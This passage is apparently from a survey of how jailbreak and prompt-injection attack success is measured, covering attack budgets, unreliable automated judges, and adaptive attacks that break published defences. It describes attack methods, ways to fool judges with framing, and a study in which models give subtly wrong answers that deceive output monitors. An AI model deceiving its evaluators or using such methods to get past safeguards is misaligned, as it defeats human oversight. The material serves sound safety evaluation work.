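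In HarmBench's tests, longer responses led to lower ASRs. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that fixing a common response length solves the problem, because adding text to the end of a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless. They suspect that judges make more or different errors on longer responses, in which case a common length would hide those errors without correcting them.

A single token limit can also be unfair to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer and may run out of space. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) allows these models 3,072 tokens and others 1,024, then shows the judge at most the first 1,024 tokens of the visible answer.

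### Equal budgets and success curves

The most direct remedy is to give every attack the same budget. He et al. did this for 11 attacks, allowing each at most 100 responses from the target model per request. Refusals, failed attempts and responses used to prepare the attack all counted toward this limit. They plotted the attack success rate at each budget from 1 to 100 on 200 HarmBench requests.

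On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, an attack in which a second model explores a branching tree of prompts, had a success rate of 60.5% after five responses, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 responses, Best-of-N was ahead by 96.0% to 91.5%. The early lead is well beyond chance, but the final gap of 4.5 points on 200 requests is not, so it is safer to conclude that TAP lost its advantage than that Best-of-N overtook it. Across five target models, Best-of-N averaged 81.3%, higher than six of the seven attacks that use a second language model to write or revise prompts.

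The number of attempts can matter just as much when evaluators compare target models. Beyer and colleagues attacked Google's Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B with GCG. With one response per request, Gemma looked safer, with an attack success rate of 25% compared with 32% for Llama. With 50 responses, Gemma looked less safe, at 73% compared with 65%. Neither gap is convincing on 100 requests. A variant of GCG gives clearer evidence. Its success rate was 37% on both models with one response, but with 50 it was 84% on Gemma and 68% on Llama. Gemma seems to fail occasionally on more requests than Llama does.

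Researchers disagree about what the budget should count. He and colleagues count responses from the target because every attack needs them and evaluators can count them even for a closed model. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) instead plots risk against total computation, and reports that models can look robust when evaluators count queries but fail badly when they count computation. The two counts can differ greatly. Beyer and colleagues estimate that one step of GCG's search takes as much computation as 92 short responses. In He and colleagues' tests, an attack called ReNeLLM needed an average of 3.9 responses from the target, but it made many calls to its own helper model before each one.

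Counting responses from the target is the better measure for attacks on a commercial service, where an attacker may lose the account after a few suspicious messages. Computation is the better measure when someone attacks an open model on private hardware, because only the hardware limits how many responses they can draw. Neither measure includes the time people spend writing attack templates by hand.

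Beyer and colleagues also tested whether elaborate searches justify the computation they use. They added repeated sampling to five existing attacks and raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points for the same amount of computation. They then tested the prompts from each stage of the searches separately, sampling 50 responses per prompt. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently produced better prompts as the search went on. Some of the success that papers credit to the search method may therefore come from the extra attempts made during the search.

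A repeated-sampling baseline would expose this. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that if an attack gets five responses per request, evaluators should send the unmodified request once and, separately, five times with the same settings. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N as a tougher baseline, since it changes the request's wording slightly each time.

Evaluators can calculate many of these figures afterwards if they save the verdict on every response. For repeated sampling, if c of n saved responses to a request succeeded, the chance that a random K of them include at least one success is

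1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. With 2 successes among 100 responses, for example, the best-of-10 chance is 19%. This does not work for attacks whose later prompts depend on earlier responses, which need their attempts kept in order. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define their ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code, so readers often cannot correct a mismatch themselves.

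### Results across configurations

Equal budgets still leave many choices open, such as which prompt template an attack uses or how many examples it gives the target. Researchers often try several configurations and report the best. Maple and colleagues propose reporting two further figures. The first is the Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM):

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

A VSM of 0 means every configuration did equally well, and a value near 1 means the best result was exceptional. The second figure, Union Coverage, is the share of requests that at least one configuration broke.

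PAIR was tested on 100 HarmBench requests, with three templates and one to three rounds of revision. On Mistral 7B, the best of the nine configurations had an ASR of 69%, but the mean was 39.7%, which gives a VSM of 0.425. At least one of the three templates succeeded on 88% of the requests. A second attack teaches the target model a code and then sends the request in that code. Its best configuration on Mistral 7B reached 81%, against a mean of 16% over 36 configurations, and at least one configuration succeeded on every request. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best configuration reached only 17%, but at least one configuration succeeded on 43% of the requests.

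Reporting the best ASR assumes that a competent attacker will use the best configuration. Maple and colleagues agree that this figure is useful, but point out that an attacker can also switch configurations when one fails. Readers cannot calculate the union from papers that report only an ASR for each configuration, because those papers do not show which requests each one broke. Chouldechova and colleagues also found "Top-1" used inconsistently, for both the success rate of the single best prompt and the share of requests that at least one prompt broke. If two stories each get the bookshop assistant to reveal 40 of 100 endings, with no overlap, the first figure is 40% and the second is 80%.

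Union Coverage, like any best-of-K rate, grows with the number of attempts. Some of the rise from 17% to 43% on Llama may therefore come from having 36 chances instead of one. To measure how much, evaluators would have to run the best configuration 36 times and compare the results.

The VSM depends on which configurations the evaluators include. In the Llama test, 24 of the 36 configurations never succeeded, and the VSM was 0.84. Leaving out those 24 would reduce it to 0.52 for the same attack. Maple and colleagues therefore ask researchers to list every configuration they tried and its ASR, so that readers can recalculate the VSM for the configurations a real attacker might use.

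## How automated judges decide what counts as success

Researchers use different kinds of judges and ask them to count different things. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models. They found classifiers in 39, prompted language models in 35, word lists in 14 and human annotation in 13, and some papers used several. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none, so the choice of judge often determines what "success" means.

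### Word lists, classifiers, prompted models and people

A word-list judge counts a response as a success if it contains none of the listed phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It takes very little compute and always gives the same result for the same text, but it can only detect refusals.

Some automated judges are classifiers, which are models trained on labelled examples. The HarmBench classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B, takes a description of the unwanted behaviour and the response, and predicts whether the response is an instance of that behaviour. OpenAI's moderation service takes only the response, so it can detect violent or hateful text but cannot check whether the text answers the request.

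A prompted judge is a general model, such as GPT-4o, that receives the request, the response and written instructions. Wan and colleagues found instructions ranging from a one-line request for a harm score between 1 and 5 to rubrics with many rules. Researchers who use a scale must choose a cut-off. For one judge in Wan's tests, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only the top score gave 1.3%.

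The StrongREJECT rubric asks the judge whether the response refuses, then asks for ratings from 1 to 5 of how specific and how convincing it is. Souly and colleagues rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combine them:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so every refusal scores 0. A reply that doesn't refuse but gets the lowest rating on both scales also scores 0. Suppose the bookshop assistant reveals only that the murderer was someone close to the detective. A judge might rate this 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness. These ratings become 0.25 and 0.75 after rescaling, giving a score of 0.5. To turn such scores into an ASR, researchers need a threshold. Nguyen and colleagues count only scores above 0.5, so this reply would not count as a success.

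Souly's team compared nine automated judges' scores for 1,361 responses with the median rating of five human labellers. On a scale from 0 to 1, word matching overestimated success by 0.48 on average and the rubric by 0.01. The team also compared how the judges and people ranked jailbreaks by their effectiveness on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rubric's ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking. The correlation for word matching was −0.39, meaning it tended to rank jailbreaks higher when people rated them less effective.

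Researchers usually treat human labels as the standard for checking other judges, but human labellers also need a rule for what counts as success. For requests about weapons or hacking, Wan and colleagues counted instructions as a success even if they wouldn't work, but they counted a fake news story only if it could plausibly do harm. Even with a written rule, labellers may not be able to tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false.

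### The same attack at 96.0% and 2.7%

Nguyen and colleagues scored their eight attacks with a word list, with the classifier from Huang's study, and with Qwen3-30B, a language model instructed to follow the StrongREJECT rubric. One attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data, then translates the answer back into English. In 150 cases of this attack (50 requests on each of three models), the word list counted 144 successes (96.0%), the classifier 94 (62.7%) and the rubric judge 4 (2.7%). The attack ranked first of the eight under the word list and the classifier, and last under the rubric.

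The team read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 merely translated the request into English. A translation contains no refusal phrase, so the word list counts it as a success even though the attacker has learned nothing.

The rubric was more lenient than the classifier on some attacks. DeepInception, which uses a fictional scenario, had no successes in 150 cases under the classifier and 56 under the rubric. An attack that uses persuasive rewording had 10 under the classifier and 79 under the rubric. Nobody labelled these responses by hand, so it is unclear which judge was wrong. The rubric's result for the persuasive attack calls for extra caution because the Qwen3-30B model that applied the rubric had also written the persuasive prompts.

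Wan and colleagues had human labels for a similar comparison, although only from their first author. They attacked two Llama models with GCG, using all 520 AdvBench requests, and gave the 1,040 responses to eight judges. By the human labels, the attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% to Llama 3, a difference that chance could easily explain. OpenAI's moderation service gave rates of 3.5% and 7.7%, a statistically significant difference that makes Llama 3 look weaker. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 3 look stronger, though this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

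Most of the moderation service's false alarms on Llama 3 were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Most of the successes that the HarmBench classifier missed on the same model were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake reviews.

For the two models together, the moderation service's ASR was 5.6%, fairly close to the human figure of 4.6%. But the service found only 13 of the 48 real successes, and 45 of the 58 responses it flagged were failures. These two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so a total that matches the human one is weak evidence that a judge works.

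Security teams face the same problem with automated scanners, programs that run large batches of attacks and report an attack success rate for each category. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) examined Garak, an open-source scanner whose built-in judges mostly apply fixed rules. They rescored its results on three models using Grok-4.1 as a prompted judge. Grok-4.1's verdicts differed from Garak's on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of responses in six.

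To compare the judges, the team used a third, GPT-5.2, as the reference. In the 22 disputed categories, the built-in judges agreed with GPT-5.2 72% of the time and Grok agreed with it 89% of the time, although the fixed rules did better in four categories. GPT-5.2 agreed with one human annotator on 93% of 200 responses. The 72% and 89% measure agreement with another language model, which may share some of Grok's mistakes.

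The paper also reports that ASRs can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. This is an upper bound, not an observed difference. Erez and colleagues calculated the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed and drew it as a band above and below Grok's ASR. Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the total, so the two judges' ASRs may differ by less.

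### From a judge's errors to a wrong score

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a judge's errors change the ASR. Let a be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. The real successes add TPR × a to the reported rate. The failures make up the remaining 1 − a of the responses and add FPR × (1 − a). With one response per request, the expected score is therefore

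E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Suppose two models are equally safe, with a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right on 80% of the responses from each.

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

Model B looks 14 points less safe only because the judge makes a different mix of errors on its responses.

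Chouldechova and colleagues point to published cases in which a judge's errors depend on the target model or the attack. In one earlier study, judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 as a harmful answer, but rarely made that error on other models. Some attacks add nonsense strings that may cause the target to produce irrelevant text, and common judges sometimes classify such text as a success.

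False positives matter most when real successes are rare. A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 is about 95% accurate on a well-defended model. If the true success rate is 2%, the expected measured ASR is 6.7%. If the developer halves the true rate to 1%, the expected measured ASR falls only to 5.9%. Most of the successes counted in both tests are false positives, which hide most of the relative improvement.

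### Correcting the score, and when the correction fails

If evaluators know the two error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language-model judges and estimates both error rates from a sample of human-labelled responses. For model B above, the estimator gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5, the true rate.

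However, the labelled sample must resemble the responses under test. If evaluators measured the judge's error rates on model B and used them to correct model A's result, they would get (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60, or about 27%, which is much further from the truth than the uncorrected 46%. Reusing the rates assumes that the judge behaves the same way on every model, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains, and this assumption is in doubt when evaluators compare models.

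The correction also becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close. If they are 0.55 and 0.45, the denominator is only 0.10, so a one-percentage-point error in the ASR becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. No formula can recover the information lost when a judge hardly separates successes from failures.

When the observed ASR is low, the corrected rate can be negative, which is impossible for a true rate. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, an observed ASR of 3% gives a corrected rate of −2.4%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024), a paper on screening tests, notes that this happens whenever the observed rate is below the FPR. Chance may have lowered the observed rate, or the judge may have a lower FPR on these responses than on the labelled sample.

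A score of zero can also mislead. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, describes a judge that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. If a judge catches a fifth of individual failures and never raises a false alarm, finding none in 100 responses is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 15%. Evaluators need human labels to find out how many failures the judge misses.

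Some researchers use a simpler correction and multiply the measured ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are real successes. The product equals TPR × a, where a is the true success rate. This removes false positives but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed, so it works only when the TPR is close to 1.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compares automated judges on 596 responses that people had already labelled for HarmBench. The human majority counted about 45% of them as successes. Gao's figures imply an attack success rate (ASR) of 53% for the HarmBench classifier, and of 36%, 8% and 3% for three small language models with the same grading instructions. The classifier had a precision of 0.835 and caught 97% of the successes, so multiplying its ASR by its precision gives 44%, close to the human figure. The model with an ASR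 of 8% had a precision of 0.94 but caught only 17% of the successes, so the same correction leaves it at about 8%, far below the human figure.

These results somewhat favour the classifier because HarmBench's developers had collected the 596 responses to validate it. The three language models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger models with better instructions might miss far fewer successes.

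### Near-chance accuracy on the hardest responses

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) reached the most pessimistic result about judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They used 100 randomly chosen HarmBench requests to attack four open models (Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B). The five attacks were repeated direct requests, GCG, PAIR, Best-of-N, and a version of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search.

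People rated 6,642 responses on a scale from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the study treated ratings of 3 or above as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 responses themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. When they reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts. Labellers had to count an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work.

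The researchers tested four judges against these labels: the HarmBench classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. The main test used 2,746 responses, half of them harmful for each pair of model and attack, so a judge with no skill would score 50%. Average accuracy was barely higher (the preprint gives both 53% and 57%). On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B.

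A different cut-off would not have solved the problem. JailJudge gave a harmful response from Llama 3.1 8B a higher score than a harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack, when guessing would achieve 50%.

The researchers also asked whether agreement between judges shows that they are right. If p is the share of judges that call a response harmful, their concordance score is

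1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The agreement score is 1 when all the judges agree and 0 when they split evenly. With four judges, a three-to-one split gives 0.19. For several of the 100 requests, the judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong. A majority vote would not fix these errors, because the judges make the same mistakes.

Judge errors also changed the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate at first, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, probably because false alarms build up over Best-of-N's many attempts. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged response had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, five of them would include at least one harmful response 71% of the time.

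The sample was unusually hard, however, because it left out most plain refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge. To save money, the team first ran a small model that Souly's group had trained to imitate the StrongREJECT rubric, and people labelled only the responses it scored above 0.5. They judged 1,437 of these responses harmful, or 22%. The preprint appears to swap the percentages, printing 78% beside this number and 22% beside the 5,205 harmless responses. The abstract of the version accepted at ICML, a machine-learning conference, repeats the total of 6,642 but not the split.

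A judge can do no better than chance on a sample of flagged responses, half harmful and half harmless, and still be right about most responses in an ordinary run. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses, 900 of them plain refusals. The judge rejects the refusals and flags the other 100 as successes, but only 22 of those are harmful. It is right about 922 of the 1,000 responses, or 92%. On the balanced sample it would be right only half the time, because it flagged every response in it. The measured attack success rate (ASR) would be 10%, when the true rate is 2.2%.

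The coin-flip comparison therefore exaggerates how often judges are wrong overall. But an ASR counts flagged responses, so errors among them matter more than a judge's success with obvious refusals. The study also cannot show how many real successes the first judge missed, since nobody labelled the responses it rejected.

ReliableBench, one of two new test sets from Schwinn and colleagues, keeps the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. Schwinn and colleagues chose these requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new responses may be lower. Leaving out requests that are hard to judge also narrows what a benchmark covers. If judges struggle with subtle propaganda, for example, a test without it provides little evidence of whether a model will write propaganda.

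JudgeStressTest contains 971 responses on which at most one of four judges matched the human label. Developers can use it to test new judges. Responses that some judges mislabel seem to be hard for others too. On responses that three of the judges got wrong, the fourth judge's accuracy dropped, in one case to 17%.

### Responses that fool a judge

A judge can change its verdict when only the style of a response changes. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that such changes could increase a judge's miss rate for harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. With text designed to deceive the judge, they got some judges to label every harmful response safe.

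Gao added harmless text around responses that each judge had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful part unchanged. For the three judges that were prompted models, at least one of four kinds of framing reversed the verdict on 57% to 100% of the responses, though the 100% figure comes from only 16 responses. For the HarmBench classifier, the rate was only 3.4%, but a search program with access to the classifier's weights reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. Two people then checked 80 responses whose verdicts had been reversed by either method and confirmed that the harmful content was still there, although the framing had misled one of them in two cases.

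These errors make an ASR too low. If a model's usual style resembles the framing that causes a judge to misclassify responses, the model will look safer than it is.

A judge can also overcount successes when an attack uses it to choose prompts. The search may find responses that the judge wrongly accepts, and if the same judge produces the final score, nobody will notice the errors. In experiments by Schwinn and colleagues, human ratings of the responses' harmfulness stayed roughly flat as the searches went on. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using a different judge for the final score where possible.

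The target model can also mislead a judge. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found that some leading models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but contain subtle errors that make them harmless in practice. These answers fooled all the tested monitors that read only a model's output. More capable models were better at producing such answers, and the tendency to give them varied unpredictably even within one family of models.

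A benchmark would count these fake answers as successful attacks and make the model look less safe. Whether that is an error depends on how the benchmark defines success. Schwinn's labellers would have counted a fake answer as harmful if it looked like an attempt to comply, but an attacker who needed correct information would have gained nothing from it. Panfilov and colleagues could reliably detect the fake answers with probes, which are simple classifiers that use the model's internal activity. Outside evaluators usually can't use probes on a closed model because they see only its responses, so they would need a person or program that can check the facts.

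### Where automated judges work well

The main argument for automated judges is cost. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 on human labels for 1,361 responses, or about $1.84 per response for labels from five people. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they could run and score a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 requests in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar.

The better judges also agree well with people on more typical samples. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. Five used the same underlying language model, so differences between those five came mainly from their methods. The StrongREJECT rubric agreed with the human labels on 89.5% of the first set and 93.0% of the second. JADES splits each request into smaller questions, scores the answer to each and combines the scores. It was the most accurate judge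 on both sets, at 92.3% and 95.2%, though its developers had created the first set, which may have favoured it.

Mu's second set contains no refusals, so the lack of easy cases cannot fully explain the near-chance results of Schwinn and colleagues. Both studies tested the HarmBench classifier, which did well in Mu's. Schwinn's responses had all passed another judge first, and many came from small models under attacks that can distort their output, whereas Mu's second set came from GPT-4o mini alone. Only 73 of the 330 responses in that set were successes, so a judge that rejected everything would be right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge reached 85.5%, but more than a third of the responses it flagged as successes were failures.

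Llama Guard 3 was one of the four judges in Schwinn's study, yet in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) it agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 responses. All five errors were safe responses that it counted as compliance. The researchers had sampled the responses from across their own experiments, so the 94.8% is better evidence of their results' reliability than an accuracy figure from another dataset would be.

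The repeated-sampling test by Nguyen and colleagues offers weaker but encouraging evidence for rubrics, since the rubric judge's 50% was close to the 42% from manual review. The reviewer used no written criterion, and totals can be similar because errors cancel out. But the team also reports that the reviewer agreed with most of the cases the rubric judge had counted as successes.

Evaluators can save time by having a program filter responses before people review them. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a 2024 study of attacks by people and programs, used GPT-4o to filter responses to automated attacks and had people review whatever it flagged. In a check against human labels, GPT-4o missed none of the harmful responses to these attacks but wrongly flagged many partial or irrelevant answers, which the reviewers could remove. It missed more of the harmful responses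 that human attackers obtained over several turns, so using it to filter those would have discarded real successes before anyone saw them.

Large benchmarks now build human checks into their design. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) combined several language-model judges and calibrated them against human labels. The judges still tended to label safe responses as unsafe. The paper also left one of its twelve attacks out of the results because of a limitation in the judging.

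## Fixed attack lists and attackers who adapt

Even a perfect judge can score only the attacks that evaluators try. Many evaluators use a static attack set, a fixed list written before the defence was known. Suppose the bookshop adds a filter that blocks any message about a librarian. The librarian story, which used to reveal 40 endings out of 100, now reveals none. But a blocked customer can tell the same story about a proofreader. The 0% score is correct for the librarian story, but it doesn't measure how many endings a persistent customer could get, which is what the shop needs to know.

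Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works and picks the attack that suits it best. For a defence D, they want to know

worst-case ASR(D) = the highest ASR(a, D) over all attacks a that the threat model allows

A static set contains only some of these attacks, so apart from sampling error its highest ASR is a lower bound on the worst case. An ASR of 60% shows that the defence is weak, but an ASR of 0% does not rule out a worst case of 100%. An adaptive attack, designed or tuned against the particular defence, also gives only a lower bound, but usually a higher one that is closer to the worst case.

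### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers had the same problem with image classifiers, programs that label pictures and can be made to give the wrong label by slight changes to an image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that such changes can often reduce a classifier with superhuman accuracy to random guessing. Many published defences scored well against fixed attacks. Athalye and colleagues broke these defences in 2018 by adapting the attacks to them, as Ma, Li and colleagues recount in *AutoDojo* (2026). In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose developers had already run adaptive tests. The adaptive tests that developers run on their own defences may therefore also be too weak.

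Image classifiers were easier to attack systematically than language models are. Under the usual rules, which Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position*, the attacker could change each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount and succeeded if the classifier gave a wrong label. Programs could calculate which changes would increase the classifier's error, and they found better attacks than people did. An attacker of a language model can write anything, and whether the response is harmful is a matter of judgment. Automated search is also harder because text changes at least a whole word at a time. People still devise many of the best attacks.

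### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reports adaptive tests of 12 defences for language models. Some of the defences add instructions to the prompt, some retrain the model, some screen text with a classifier, and some rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their own papers, but most had rates above 90% under adaptive attack.

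The team used four families of search:

- Gradient-based search uses the model's internals to estimate which changes of wording would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding its better attempts.
- Evolutionary search has a language model revise the most promising earlier attempts.
- Human attackers work by trial and error.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work. They also checked by hand that the successful attacks had not merely exploited flaws in the scoring program.

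Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. According to the paper's summary, their ASRs rose from as low as 1% under a static attack to above 95% under evolutionary search. These tests used 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated office, messaging and travel tasks. The detailed results depend heavily on the target model, as these figures for two of the four models show. PIGuard is a classifier that screens for injections, and MELON compares the agent's actions with those in a second, altered run.

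| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack, a single fixed template, never worked on GPT-5 Mini even without a defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped that model. Under the search, Spotlighting seems to have reduced the ASR from 75% to 47%. A gap of 28 points on 80 cases is too large for the choice of cases to explain, but the team ran the search only once per case and found that results varied a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompt-based defences add no robustness, which fits the results for the other three models better than those for GPT-5 Mini.

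Attacks can also succeed more often when the attacker knows more about the defence. Against MELON on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of MELON's paper and code.

The results do not rank the 12 defences, because the team tested each one on the benchmarks its developers had used, with different attacks, and warns that the numbers are not necessarily comparable. The study also left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted material, because the attack would fail by design in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems can handle fewer kinds of task. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that developers still test defences that work outside the model mostly on static sets, and that no standard,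 independent adaptive test exists for them. The failures of the 12 defences are strong evidence against trusting low scores on static tests, but they do not show that every kind of defence fails.

### Human competitions as a measuring instrument

Nasr's team recruited its human attackers through an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants and the evolutionary search attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one participant succeeded on every scenario, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. However, this compares a large group of people with a single run of a program. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, and the search outperformed the other two.

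The competition's success rates per submission are harder to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 43.7% succeeded against Spotlighting. Spotlighting probably did not make the model that much easier to attack. Each challenge attracted a different mix of skilled and unskilled participants, and the scoring rewarded short attacks, so participants who had already succeeded had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions.

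Larger competitions have the same difficulty. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. The paper also gives an average ASR of 12.7%, which must come from a different way of counting or averaging. When the organisers replayed a subset of the attacks, the ASR for most models was close to 100% within ten queries. This rate is much higher than 3.4% because it applies to an attacker who starts with attacks that have already worked, while the 3.4% covers every attempt by every participant.

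*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a 2026 competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If participants had spread their attempts evenly, even 0.5% would mean about 100 successful attacks on Claude. The rates can help compare models if equally skilled people tried equally hard on each.

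### How large the gap is in newer studies

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026; not the *Fair ASR* team) compared static and adaptive attacks on seven prompt-injection defences, taking the highest ASR for each defence under each type of attack. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the average of these figures rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average rose by 11.5 points. Three defences had low static ASRs on Qwen, but adaptive attacks reached 25.0% against MetaSecAlign, 30.0% against MELON and 50.0% against PIGuard.

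Part of this gap may come from the choice of test cases. The team ran the static attacks on 420 cases but had the resources to run the adaptive attacks on only 40, and it chose cases in which the undefended model was already vulnerable. The small sample also adds uncertainty, since the 95% interval around 50% runs from about 35% to 65% with 40 cases.

It is fairer to compare defended and undefended models on the same 40 cases. Averaged over six adaptive attacks, the ASR on Qwen was 32.1% with no defence, 33.8% with PIGuard and 12.5% with MetaSecAlign. Under static attacks, the ASR had been almost the same with PIGuard (3.3%) and MetaSecAlign (3.5%). The adaptive tests suggest that MetaSecAlign gives real protection against an attacker who adapts, while PIGuard gives little or none.

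*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate websites. The attacker controlled a pop-up on a page and tried to make the agent sign in, grant a permission or download a file. An optimising program was given details of how each defence worked and had up to ten rounds to revise a page. The team then tested the chosen page in three new runs. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 91.99% for agents that read both screenshots and page code, and 91.87% for agents that saw only screenshots.

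Most of these defences had already failed before the attacker adapted. Averaged over the defences, the team's fixed pages had a success rate of about 81% against the first type of agent and 78% against the second. Adapting the attack greatly increased the ASR for only a few defences. Against SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, the ASR rose from 15.9% to 80.6% on the first type and from 24.3% to 78.3% on the second. Several of the defences had reduced the ASR to nearly zero on pages from an older benchmark, but a new static set that the developers had not seen was enough to defeat many of the defences.

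The same study shows how easily a static score can improve. When the researchers retrained one detector on their attack pages, the ASR on those pages fell from about 90% to zero. But the false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% and 76.7% for the two types of agent, apparently because the detector had learned to flag pop-ups in general.

### When an attack fails

A failed attack may mean that the defence is strong or that the attacker is weak. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that reduced the static ASR on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0% for Google's Gemma 4 12B. The researchers then tried PISmith, which trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning. In most combinations of model and defence, every attempt earned a reward of zero, so PISmith had no better attempts to compare with worse ones and could not learn. The researchers state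 that such a failed run is not evidence of robustness, and they limit their claims to static attacks.

Running the same search on the undefended model is a useful check. In tests by He, Wang and colleagues, PISmith broke only 2 of the 40 cases on Llama 3.1 8B with no defence, and 1 of 40 with the team's own defence, RETA. This comparison cannot show whether RETA works, because PISmith almost always failed even without it. Evolutionary search was more informative, with 14 successes on the undefended model and 2 with RETA. RETA kept the ASR below 10% against all six adaptive attacks, which is encouraging, but its developers ran the tests, as the developers of the thirteen broken image defences had done.

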